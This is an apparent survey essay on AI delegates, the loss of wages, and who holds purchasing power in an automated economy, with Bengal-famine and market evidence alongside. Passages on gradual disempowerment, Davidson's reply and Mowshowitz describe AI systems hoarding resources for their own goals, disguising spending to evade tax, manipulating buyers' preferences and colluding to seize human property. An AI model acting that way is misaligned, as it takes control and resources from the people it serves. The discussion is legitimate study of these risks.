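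Delegates' errors do not distort prices if they average zero, are independent of one another, and occur in a market large enough that each buyer has little effect on it. Suppose 10,000 households each want 10 loaves of bread a month, and each household's delegate buys two too many or two too few at random. Total demand will typically be off by about 200 loaves in 100,000, or 0.2%, which bakers will hardly notice, though every household will still have the wrong amount of bread. If all the delegates instead buy 12 loaves, demand is 20% too high and bakeries expand to meet it.

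Even when delegates' errors are only partly correlated, with a correlation of 0.25 between any two, the typical error in average demand is about one loaf per household, or 10%, and adding more households barely reduces it.

The errors of real delegates may not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, so better models may not fix the problem. Answering exam questions is very different from buying groceries, but Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that AI shopping agents also have systematic biases. *LLM Consumer Behavior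 Theory* (2026) reviews early signs that AI buyers choose more uniformly than people do, and notes that researchers have hardly studied how this would affect total demand. Human errors aren't independent either, since advertising and fashion push many shoppers the same way.

Consumers can gain even when the AI agents that shop for them are biased. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which distorted AI choices change the shape of demand and lower prices by enough to leave consumers better off overall. The gains may be uneven. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a platform where sellers reset their prices when AI agents start to shop. No buyer loses if prices fall, but if they rise, some consumers can end up worse off than when they shopped for themselves, even when consumers gain in total.

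Hadfield and Koh expect worse failures where AI also handles production. They cite a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines that copy themselves eventually drive human consumption to zero.

### The welfare theorems with AI delegates

Perrier adapts the first welfare theorem to an economy in which the chooser may not be the person whose welfare counts. A competitive equilibrium is still Pareto efficient, with people's rights counted alongside their goods, if seven conditions hold. Two of them are close to the usual assumptions about price-taking and preferences.

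The other five are additions. Before trade begins, society must decide whose welfare counts, including whether any AI system's does. Every right that affects welfare must have a price, an owner or legal protection. A delegate must share the objective of the person it serves, or face a charge that leads it to choose what is best for that person anyway. Anyone who manipulates another's beliefs or preferences must pay for it or face regulation. Finally, buyers must have reliable information about a product's quality, its origin and who is liable for it.

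Given all this, the proof is the same budget argument as before. The original theorem is the special case in which every machine is just a tool, rights do not vary, and buyers can verify everything.

These conditions assume a great deal. The condition on delegates requires them to end up choosing what is best for people, which is most of what one would want the theorem to establish. Perrier treats the list partly as a way to find out which assumption has failed when markets clear but people fare badly. For example, a firm might sell a cheap service while reshaping its customers' preferences, or AI-generated certificates might let fraudulent goods sell at the same price as genuine ones. If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the outcome may still be efficient.

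Perrier also limits how much welfare a person can lose by delegating a purchase. The loss is at most twice the largest gap, in either direction, between the person's welfare from a purchase and the score the delegate gives it, among all the purchases the person can afford. Suppose cooking the vegetables in the fridge is worth 8 to a man and a pizza is worth 5, but his delegate scores them 6 and 7. Each score is off by 2, so the limit is 4. The delegate orders the pizza, and he loses 3. The limit makes sense only if welfare and the delegate's scores are on the same scale. Sales figures can show which option the delegate scored higher, but not the size of the gap between its scores and the person's welfare.

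In the companion paper, Perrier discusses the second theorem, which holds that a society can redistribute property and leave the rest to trade. He lists seven conditions that the standard proof would need in an economy with very capable AI. One is convexity, a familiar requirement that is easier to meet when the population is large and each member is negligible. Others require a settled answer to whose welfare counts and a way to verify outcomes. Two concern AI systems whose preferences depend on context, or which can rewrite and copy themselves. These two conditions matter most if such systems have welfare of their own.

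The remaining two conditions bear directly on a basic income. Some rights may be worth more to people than any amount of money. If the right to overrule one's delegate is one of them, a transfer cannot make up for losing it, and the law has to protect the right itself. People must also be safe from manipulation between receiving a transfer and spending it. Suppose a government moves $400 from A to B so that B can buy more medicine, but before he shops, a firm's AI system persuades him that he wants a yacht. The market still clears, but not at the allocation the transfer was meant to produce. This condition allows ordinary learning, as long as it does not lead B to prefer something else he could afford.

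Perrier shows only that the standard proof needs these conditions, so some other arrangement might still reach the same allocation. But without these conditions, a government can't handle fairness just by dividing up money and leave efficiency to the market, because what people get for their money also depends on which rights they have and who can influence their choices.

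## Models of who holds the purchasing power after wages

In the robot economy, A and B own the robot-hours by assumption and never lose them. A real economy without wages would build new machines every year, and someone would have to own those too. Economists and AI researchers have modelled where the income from machines would go, and they disagree about whether people as a group would keep it and about which people would.

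### Whether people would keep the money at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their economic influence without any AI system setting out to take it. In its account, earlier machines did not break the link between wages and spending because they left people other work to do. A calculator did the sums, but a person still had to decide which sums were worth doing. AI can make those decisions too, so workers who lose one job may find no other. If wages stop, households' purchasing power falls unless governments redistribute on a scale they never have before.

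Firms already use AI to help with hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers. Having people check every decision slows a firm down, so competition pushes firms to leave more decisions to AI. AI systems are also quick to copy, whereas people take years to train, and employers pay no payroll tax on software. People stop learning a skill once they expect machines to take it over. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that AI systems could control a growing share of resources, and that production would increasingly serve AI activity instead of human wants. They add that AI could at the same time weaken people's influence over government and culture, including by shaping what people want.

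"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, thanks to capital or transfers, but their share of the economy keeps shrinking. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the supply chains that serve people shrink until they fail.

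A variant of the robot economy shows how relative disempowerment could become absolute. Suppose A and B keep their 100 robot-hours, while AI systems start with another 100 and double their holding every year. After ten years the AI systems own 102,400 hours, and A and B have about 0.1% of the total. If robot-hours are the only scarce input, A and B can still buy 19 units of medicine and 81 yachts. But suppose everyone also rents land, which is in fixed supply, and spends a tenth of their money on it. A and B get half the land at the start and about a thousandth of it ten years later. If A and B owned the land, the AI systems would pay them rent, and the same competition would make them rich. Being outbid therefore harms people only if they don't own the scarce inputs that AI systems need, or can't keep them.

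Tom Davidson's reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), centres on ownership. He grants that wages will end, but he argues that if nobody earns wages, including the AI systems, all income is capital income, and people own the capital. He also sees no reason why competition would force owners to let machines own themselves. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and collect the profits without ever checking on it.

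Davidson expects that if AI systems did earn wages, copying would drive those wages down. Suppose a system earns $3 an hour and uses $1 of computing power an hour. Running more copies is profitable until competition between them has pushed earnings down to about $1. Each copy then has nothing left to spend after paying for computing power, and its earnings go to whoever owns the computers. If AI systems somehow kept earning more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the proceeds to people.

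Readers raised two problems with this in the comments. First, AI systems might earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and stay ahead for a long time, as some firms do even though competition pushes firms' revenues towards their costs too. Second, AI systems could disguise their own consumption as business spending, which would make it hard to tax. Davidson found the second point interesting because such spending would let AI systems steer production even if nobody paid them a wage.

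Jan Kulveit answered that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them, so people without wages would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why, since every property right already depends on enforcement. Another commenter replied that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension might. This is a good answer, because a worker can earn again after a thief or a government takes her savings.

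Kulveit also warned that money can belong to people in name only. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through civil war, an execution and the threat of more, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of control.

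Davidson expects a small fraction of people to own most of the capital, and he takes the resulting concentration of power seriously. He does not think people in general would do well, but he doubts that everyone, including owners, would lose out unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they did not reliably pursue what their owners wanted. He guesses that if misalignment were solved, the disempowerment of all humans would be about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power.

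Concentrated ownership would be enough to stop demand from tracking welfare, even if humans owned everything. If A owned all 100 robot-hours and B none, all income would go to human owners, as Davidson says, but B would get no medicine. Davidson briefly suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum of money, and require them to invest it and live on the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on a new decision to redistribute each year.

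### Owning machines that earn nothing

Davidson's argument also assumes that capital keeps producing income for its owners. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) construct an economy in which it stops doing so. Hadfield and Koh cite this model as a failure of the first welfare theorem.

Firms combine hardware with electricity, and people own both the firms and the electricity. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit. With H units of hardware, total output is F(H, 1). Firms have to replace the hardware in each round of production, so people can consume

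C = F(H, 1) − H

Consumption is highest when one more unit of hardware adds exactly one unit of output.

Software determines how each machine divides its output. A machine of type h first makes h copies of itself, including its software, and then uses its remaining capacity to make consumer goods. Its owner decides only how much electricity to give it. The ideal machine has h = 1, so it replaces itself once and makes consumer goods with the rest. Occasionally a copying error produces a machine of, say, type 1.01, which makes slightly too many copies.

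Whether the faulty type spreads depends on how well buyers can read a machine's software. If they can read it perfectly, the price of a type 1.01 machine can fall to zero. A firm that owned one would then gain nothing by making extra copies, so it would not supply enough power for them, and the fault would not spread. If buyers can't tell the types apart, every machine gets the same electricity, and the type that copies itself fastest takes over.

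Ely and Szentes are most interested in the cases between these extremes, where buyers get a noisy signal of how many copies a machine made. The signal equals the true number plus an error between −a and a. Proper machines make one copy each, so any signal above 1 + a exposes a faulty one. Suppose buyers are as strict as possible and scrap every copy that comes with such a signal. Faulty machines of type h still multiply in each generation by at least

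h × G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x.

Suppose the error lies between −0.1 and 0.1, with larger errors steadily less likely. Buyers catch a machine that makes 10% too many copies half the time, so its type multiplies by 1.1 × 0.5, or 0.55, each generation and dies out. They catch a machine that makes 1% too many copies only 0.5% of the time, so its type multiplies by about 1.005 and is about 140 times as common after 1,000 generations. A smaller fault gives a smaller advantage in copying, but the chance of detection shrinks much faster, so some fault is small enough to spread however precise the signal is.

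Only one equilibrium can withstand such invasions, and in it machines make only machines. Hardware and electricity both have a price of zero. People still own all the firms and electricity, but they have no income and nothing to buy. The first welfare theorem assumes that buyers know what they are getting, and in this model an arbitrarily small gap in that knowledge is enough to reduce human consumption to zero.

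Besides imperfect transparency, the result requires large signal errors to become gradually rarer, with no sudden cut-off. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, strict buyers would have a 5% chance of catching a machine that made 1% too many copies. Its type would multiply by about 0.96 and die out, so the proof would fail. This assumption is mild, because real measurement errors usually tail off. The assumptions that nobody can rewrite the software and that no government notices the shops emptying are more doubtful. Ely and Szentes let people unplug machines, but no single firm would gain by doing so. The model is therefore a better guide to an economy steered by prices alone than to one with a regulator that can recall faulty machines.

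### Taxing consumption and harvesting capital

If markets left ordinary people with too little money, governments could try to redistribute some to them through taxes. Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages according to who uses the economy's output. In the first stage, people earn little from work but remain the main consumers. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption.

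Taxes on wages fade in the first stage. Let α be the share of income that goes to capital, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls. The most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, this comes to 46% of output when capital receives 40% of income, and about 1% when capital receives 99%.

A tax on consumption still works at this stage, because it reaches money from any source when people spend it. Suppose the government taxes what A and B buy and pays the proceeds back to them in equal amounts, and that both spend all they have. If the tax adds 100% to every price, the goods A can buy fall in value from $900 to $700, measured before tax, and B's rise from $100 to $300. At 900%, the figures are $540 and $460. Even higher rates can bring both as close to $500 as the government likes. Evasion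 and administrative costs limit the rate, and so does people's ability to do things for themselves instead of buying them. A tax makes dishwashers more expensive but not washing up by hand, so at very high rates many people would wash up by hand. Just keeping a government running would take a lower rate. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%.

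A consumption tax raises no revenue from output that people do not consume. Korinek and Lockwood describe two ways most output could escape such a tax. AI systems might accumulate resources for their own goals, or a few people might own the AI industry, already have everything they want to buy, and reinvest nearly all the profits. In either case, a government would have to tax capital directly, despite the effect on saving.

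They treat the choice of a rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. In their model an AI entity owns all the capital, K, which yields total resources of AK each year. The entity spends a fraction 1 − γ of this on its own goals. The government takes a fraction τ of the rest and gives it to people, and the entity reinvests what remains. People therefore receive τγAK this year, and next year's capital is (1 − τ)γAK. If people have logarithmic utility and value each year's utility at β times the year before, their total utility, leaving out terms that the tax doesn't affect, is

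ln τ / (1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)²

This is highest when τ = 1 − β, so the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future. If β is 0.96, a common estimate, the best tax rate is 4%. It does not depend on how productive the machines are or on what the AI entity wants.

Suppose 100 units of capital become 120 in a year, after the entity's own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 units in the first year, and capital grows by 15.2%. A 50% tax gives them 60 units in the first year but shrinks the capital by 40% a year, so four years later they receive less than under the 4% tax. The 4% figure depends on logarithmic utility. If people care more about steady consumption over time, they should take more while they are poor, and in one such variant the best rate is about 11%.

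Under the 4% harvest, people's consumption would rise every year, but they would never receive more than 4% of the economy's resources. This is relative disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, except that the human share would hold steady instead of shrinking. The harvest also relies on a government that can collect taxes every year from an entity that owns everything. The model specifies how much people should ask for but doesn't explain why the entity would pay.

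### Which people would own the capital

Even if humans continue to own capital, very few of them might end up owning it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) revives Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because extra tools add little without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Machines that don't need anyone to operate them would remove this check on inequality.

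Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put US income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and holdings of public stocks above 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Housing makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house near Kansas City isn't useful for building robots or generating power, so its owner would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini for income could settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

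People save at different rates. Suppose two people start with equal wealth and both earn 20% a year on it, but one saves 90% of her income and the other saves half. Their wealth grows by 18% and 10% a year, and after 50 years the first is about 33 times as rich as the second. Large investors can also buy into private firms that are closed to small savers, and the share of US corporate capital in such firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Poor countries would also fall behind, because they have caught up mostly by putting underused workers to better use.

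Patient investors would affect consumer demand less than their wealth suggests, at least for a while. In the example, the saver at first spends only a fifth as much as her neighbour and puts the rest of her income into new machines, but fifty years later she spends nearly seven times as much. If consumer purchases determined what the robots made, production would eventually reflect the concentration of wealth, but only after a delay.

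Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that the economy would ever reach this point. Accumulation alone could eliminate labour's share only if capital grew without limit, which requires that one more machine always be worth buying. But fast progress makes machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a return of 3%, each new machine has to yield more than 33% a year, however many there already are. If land or anything else becomes scarce enough to push the yield below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income. The same objection applies to Restrepo's assumption that computing power grows without limit. Albrecht acknowledges that labour could also become worthless without endless growth if machines could replace people perfectly at every task. He finds this case extreme, but it is close to what McAllester's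 economy assumes.

Albrecht also objects to the remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a progressive tax on capital coordinated across countries. If savers insist on earning 3% a year after tax and the tax takes 40% of their returns, they will save less until capital is scarce enough to yield 5% before tax. With less capital per worker, wages fall, so workers end up paying much of the tax. International coordination would stop owners from moving their money abroad, but it could not stop them from saving less.

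This is a serious problem during a transition, while many people still live on wages. Once wages have gone, the tax can't lower them, but it does slow growth. Trammell and Patel accept this, and expect the slowdown to be larger than it would be today because growth would depend on saving. They concede in an addendum that a flat consumption tax could avoid it. They still prefer to tax capital because ownership would keep concentrating under the flat tax, and they want to spread control of the machines as well as the money to buy things.

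Automation would also make it easier for capital to escape a national tax. An investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new money into one of them needs about a decade to double her holdings there at a return of 5%, but less than a year at a return of 100%. Robot factories, which wouldn't need workers, could also go to places that have few of them.

### Staying an owner

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), thinks Trammell and Patel worry about the wrong problem. Their forecast assumes that people go on owning the capital, can still make sensible decisions about it, and live in a world where everyone respects their property indefinitely. If all that held, he would not much mind inequality, even if some people owned galaxies, because the economy would be so rich that a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury. But he doubts the assumptions. He argues that if AI systems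 are allowed to own property, those that aim for the highest returns will earn them and end up with all the capital.

Guive Assadi draws nearly the opposite conclusion in episode *48* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He argues for giving AI systems property rights, even if they have no use for human workers and people live entirely on income from what they own. He thinks AI systems would have a reason not to seize human property, because doing so might disrupt capital markets in general. That reason holds only if seizing human property would make AI owners fear for their own. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems could agree to take property from humans but not from one another, as governments and mobs have often taken it from wealthy groups with little power.

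People could also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge disputes the hope that humanity could live well as a rentier class in an AI economy to which it contributes little. He argues that owners can lose control when the form of capital changes. Kulveit used the same argument in his exchange with Davidson, pointing out that it is hard to own a slice of the whole economy while technology is remaking it. Suppose a household owns a thousandth of every firm, and each year new firms that it can't invest in capture a tenth of the economy's value. After 20 years the household still has all its original shares, but it owns only about an eighth as much of the economy as it did at the start.

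One commenter noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another replied that these legal restrictions also shut out most AI systems, so they favour well-connected people over everyone else. If so, Millidge's argument supports Davidson's forecast of concentration as much as it supports a forecast that humans will lose all control.

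Governments could try to prevent either outcome by choosing carefully what they hand out. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares proposals by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income. The proposals also differ in how much people's own purchases would guide production.

| | What people receive | Who chooses what they consume | Who controls the capital |
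|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash from the government | Each person | Its owners, under laws that voters can influence |
| Public services | Free services, which could include food and housing | Mainly the government | Its owners, or the state where it runs the services |
| Sovereign fund | A share of the fund's returns, as cash or services | Each person or the government | The state, as a shareholder |
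| Individual capital | Shares and their dividends | Each person | Each person, as a shareholder |

A basic income depends on taxing firms that do business in the country, whereas a sovereign fund holds shares and can collect dividends from a firm that moves abroad. Alaska's fund pays cash to residents, while Norway's supports public services. If individuals own the shares themselves, the dividends reach them without passing through the state. But owners might sell their shares and have nothing left, so some versions restrict sales, much as Americans can't borrow against their future social security payments.

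Trammell and Ho also consider giving each citizen some equipment with a switch that could shut it down. This would restore some of the leverage that workers have when they strike. They present it as an extreme case to make the idea of control concrete, and acknowledge that it could be very dangerous for essential infrastructure.

It may be too pessimistic to assume that a state will abandon people whose work it doesn't need. Nearly every rich country already makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the very poor, disabled people and above all the elderly. Each taxpayer helps to fund a legal system that makes the others pay. This arrangement has lasted for generations, which shows that people can go on receiving money long after they stop producing anything. But most of the taxpayers who support it are workers, who expect to grow old and know that they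 could become disabled. The owners of an automated economy might have no such reason to pay. Governments that live on oil revenue are closer to that position, and some writers use their history to warn of an "intelligence curse", in which states that live on AI revenue neglect their citizens.

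## Records of markets where many buyers had little money

Famines are the plainest record of what happens when some people lose their earnings while others go on buying and selling. Sen (1981), in *Poverty and famines*, studied several of them by asking how much food each group of people could command through work, trade, property or public relief. He called this their entitlement to food. For someone who lives by selling one thing, the most food he can buy is

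F = q × p / f

where q is how much he can sell, p is its price, and f is the price of food. A labourer sells days of work and a barber sells haircuts. Either can starve because he finds fewer buyers, because his price falls, or because food becomes dearer. The total amount of food in the country does not appear in the formula, though a shortage can raise f. A farmer who eats his own rice depends much less on these prices, but a failed harvest can ruin him.

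### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. An official inquiry put the deaths at about 1.5 million, but Sen calculated that the inquiry's own method gives about three million. Many victims died in epidemics of cholera, malaria and smallpox after the worst hunger had passed.

A maund of rice, about 82 pounds, cost 13 to 14 rupees wholesale in December 1942 and 37 rupees in August 1943. Around the town of Bolpur, a male labourer's daily pay rose by 35% between December 1941 and May 1943, while the price of rice rose more than fivefold, so a day's pay bought only 24% as much rice as before. By that summer, the price of a haircut bought less than a fifth as much rice as before. Hungry villagers also gave up small luxuries such as fish and milk, so the people who sold these goods lost customers.

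A survey of 386 villages recorded which rural families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944.

| Occupation | Families who became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

Peasants and sharecroppers had rice of their own, while the groups at the top of the table had to buy it. Fishermen and boatmen suffered not only from prices but also because the authorities had removed the larger boats so that Japanese invaders could not use them. Farm labourers were the largest group of destitute people in absolute numbers.

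People in Calcutta fared much better. Employers and the government supplied food to more than a million employees and their dependants, because the city's industry mattered to the war. Officials bought rice for the city at market prices, which drove up the price in the countryside. Bengal's farms produced the largest rice crop in the province's history in 1943, even though farm labourers were dying in huge numbers. The authorities protected workers whom the war effort needed, but the farms could do without the labourers who died, and in an economy without wages producers could do without all human labour.

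Sen estimated that Bengal's rice supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. He blamed the rise in prices first on war spending, which the government financed largely by printing money. Soldiers, builders and factory workers had more to spend, but farm labourers did not. Farmers and traders then held rice back, hoping to sell it for more. On this account, it is unsurprising when a market moves food away from hungry people who can't pay for it, as happened when Ireland exported food to England during its famine in the 1840s.

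### How much rice there was

Sen's critics think he greatly understated the shortage. Peter Bowbrick accuses him of misrepresenting his sources in more than 30 places and argues that scarcity explains the price of rice far better than war spending does. In one test, he estimates how much more rice the newly prosperous could have eaten. He cites official estimates that industrial workers ate 16 ounces of cereals a day and the poorest families 14. If a million people had moved from the poorer diet to the better one, they would have eaten about 20,000 tons more in a year. That is about 0.2% of a normal rice crop of nine million tons, far too little to triple the price.

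*‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) gives evidence against officials' claim, repeated for months, that hoarding caused the Bengal famine of 1943. Inspectors in the districts counted a little over 300,000 tons of rice, enough to feed the province for about 12 days, and the provincial government regarded almost none of it as surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July 1943, only 43 concerned rice. If traders had been holding large stocks, the good harvest at the end of the year should have forced them to sell and made rice very cheap. But adjusted for inflation, the price of rice in early 1944 was about the same as two years earlier.

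Ó Gráda concludes that the shortfall was real, though nobody can now measure it accurately. Even a normal crop gave the equivalent of fewer than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man, so the province had almost no margin. He mainly blames the war cabinet in London, which knew of the shortfall and would not spare enough ships to bring in grain.

The critics have the stronger argument about why rice became so expensive. But a shortage does not determine who goes without, and Sen's account of that holds up well. Families who fished were about seven times as likely to become destitute as families who farmed. Ó Gráda also compared 24 of Bengal's divisions and found that how far farm output fell did not help predict how much deaths rose. Eastern divisions lost a smaller share of their main crop, but they normally had to buy rice from elsewhere, and they suffered most. Bowbrick, in *Professor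 Sen's explanations examined*, stresses that hardship was general, since about 1.6 million of the 10.2 million rural families sold or mortgaged land, but that figure covers only families who had land.

Bengal in 1943 is an imperfect example of a working market, however. Neighbouring provinces banned grain exports, and at the height of the famine black-market rice cost far more in the east of Bengal than in the west. Better trade would have saved some people, though only those who could still pay something for food.

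### Relief in cash

India's Famine Code of 1883 required a government that declared a famine to offer public works and relief, which give people money or food they can no longer get through the market. Bengal's government did not declare a famine in 1943. Its governor explained that the government did not have enough food to provide the rations the code required.

Cash can take the place of food only if more food can be found. Sen shows this with a model based on an 1800 pamphlet by Thomas Malthus. In an illustrative version, 100 people each need a sack of grain, and there are exactly 100 sacks. Twenty rich people have $100 each and spend 30% of it on grain. Eighty poor people have $5 each and spend it all on grain. Total spending on grain is $1,000, so a sack costs $10. Each rich person gets three sacks, and each poor person half a sack.

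Now the government takes $20 from each rich person and gives $5 to each poor one. The poor spend $800 on grain and the rich spend $480, so the price rises to $12.80 a sack. Each poor person has twice as much money but gets only 56% more grain, or 0.78 of a sack. If traders could bring in more grain at $10 a sack, he would get the full sack he needs.

Malthus thought that prices had risen partly because relief let the poor go on eating, and that poor people who complained about high prices had misunderstood this. He also thought relief would fail if there was too little grain for everyone and the government kept raising payments to match the price. The price would then climb until rich and poor had the same money and all starved together.

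Transfers in an automated economy would work the same way. They would increase the supply of goods that machines can make more of cheaply. Where land or something else limits the supply, they would mostly move existing goods from rich buyers to poor ones and raise the price.

### New drugs and cheaper groceries

Rice already existed in 1943, and the market only had to distribute it. Buyers' money also influences which new products firms develop. In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) measured how strongly it does so for medicines. They used changes in the age of the population, because a good new drug creates its own market and simply comparing sales with inventions would be misleading. As the baby boomers grew up, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use expanded, regardless of which drugs laboratories were developing.

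Acemoglu and Linn divided drugs into 33 categories and worked out what share of income each age group spent on each category in the late 1990s. They held those shares fixed and multiplied them by each age group's total income in every five-year period from 1970 to 2000 to estimate each category's potential market. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs that American regulators approved in that category rose by about 4%. The actual market also grew by about 4%, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to the money people spent.

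Their theoretical model suggests that small markets may do even worse than that. The rate at which new drugs for a disease appear is

n = aY − r

or zero if that is negative. Here Y is the total income of the people who have the disease, r is the interest rate, and a combines the productivity of research with the profit that firms can make from each dollar of patients' income. Suppose r is 0.05 and aY is 0.30 for one disease. Firms then produce a new drug every four years on average. If another disease affects just as many people but they have a tenth of the income, aY is 0.03 and firms do no research on it at all. Michael Kremer has made a similar argument about malaria, whose victims can pay little for a cure.

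The money does not have to come from wages. The drug spending in the study included payments by insurers and public programmes. Acemoglu and Linn also cite Amy Finkelstein's work on policies that made vaccines more profitable, including a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccination. Clinical trials of the vaccines affected by these policies increased. Most people on Medicare have stopped working, so this is direct evidence that firms will develop products for people who live largely on transfers, as long as someone pays.

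Demand may have less influence on basic science. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) studied the decade after Medicare began to cover prescription drugs more widely. They found no causal link between market size and the amount of biomedical research. If demand has little effect on such research, more purchasing power for people with a neglected disease would encourage firms to use existing discoveries, but someone else might have to fund new ones.

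Buyers' incomes also affect the prices of everyday goods. *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations* (Jaravel, 2018) used records from about 50,000 American households that scanned the barcodes of what they bought between 2004 and 2015. Prices rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth than for the richest fifth. The gap was 0.88 points a year after including the benefit of new products, which adds up to about 10% over 11 years. For everything households buy, including housing and services, the gap was 0.37 points a year.

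Jaravel traced how population changes shifted demand between products. When demand for a type of product grew one percentage point faster, the prices of existing products of that type rose 0.42 points more slowly, because new products arrived and competition cut profit margins. Firms competed hardest for richer households, whose incomes were growing. Jaravel calculates that this process explains more than half of the gap in inflation between richer and poorer households.

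Jaravel's result depends on growth in demand, because a large market that had stopped growing did not attract the same competition. In an automated economy where transfers stayed flat while owners' incomes rose, we should expect the goods that owners buy to improve and get cheaper faster. Economists such as Joseph Schumpeter argued that new products eventually reach ordinary people, as silk stockings and cars did. Jaravel doesn't deny this, but points out that some products, such as scotch, never become things poorer people buy.

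Even a transfer that rises with inflation can fall behind the prices its recipients pay. Organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 and only 7% more in 2015. Cheaper organic food held down the official index of food prices, so food stamp benefits rose more slowly, even though most recipients don't buy organic food. If a basic income fell behind its recipients' own prices by 0.2 percentage points a year, it would lose about 6% of its purchasing power in 30 years.

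### How much the rich already spend

American producers may already depend heavily on a small group of buyers. The top 10% of earners accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics in Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Their share was about 36% three decades earlier, according to Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending*. In June 2026 Zandi put the share of the top 20% at nearly 60%. Moody's estimates that spending by the other 80% has grown 4.5% a year since the pandemic, while inflation has been 3.9% a year, according to Fortune (2026).

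The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of household spending gives very different figures. It put the top 10%'s share at 22.9% in 2024, slightly less than in 2014. Advisor Perspectives (2026) compared the two series and doubted both. Moody's infers each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its income, so any error in the saving estimate carries over. The survey shows almost no change in the top 20%'s share in 35 years, which is hard to believe when incomes have grown so much more unequal. Zandi has more confidence in his trend than in his levels, but Beacon Economics rejects both and calls his figure for the top 20% almost certainly wrong.

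On the survey's figures, the average household in the top 10% spends about 2.7 times as much as the average household in the rest. On Zandi's, it spends nearly nine times as much, the same ratio as between A and B in the robot economy. Market demand weights each household's welfare by its purchasing power, so the two estimates imply very different markets, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

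### When nobody is left to buy

Most adults in each of these economies worked. Even in Bengal, the labourers who starved had been earning a living a year or two before, and the survivors could hope to do so again. American firms that neglected poorer shoppers still needed many of them as staff, and those shoppers' wages could rise. We can't learn from these records how firms would treat a population with no prospect of earning, or what would happen to total spending if everyone's wages stopped.

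In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 of each a day and no more. When machines take over fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle and the island is poorer than it was before automation.

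In a model of the same idea, total output is

Y = K / (1 − s)

where K is basic spending that doesn't depend on income and s is the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90% of an extra dollar and owners 20%. If workers receive 60% of income, s is 0.62, and with K at 38 output is 100. If AI cuts the workers' share to 5%, s falls to 0.235. Cheaper goods raise K a little, to 40, but output still drops to about 52.

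This version assumes that the money owners don't spend disappears from the economy, though normally it would pay for new machines. But to keep output at 100, the island would have to invest more than half of everything it produced, and few owners would build machines to make goods that nobody could buy. Imas still thinks AI is unlikely to shrink the economy, because rich people have always found new things to want, wages would probably not vanish all at once, and governments would probably step in first.

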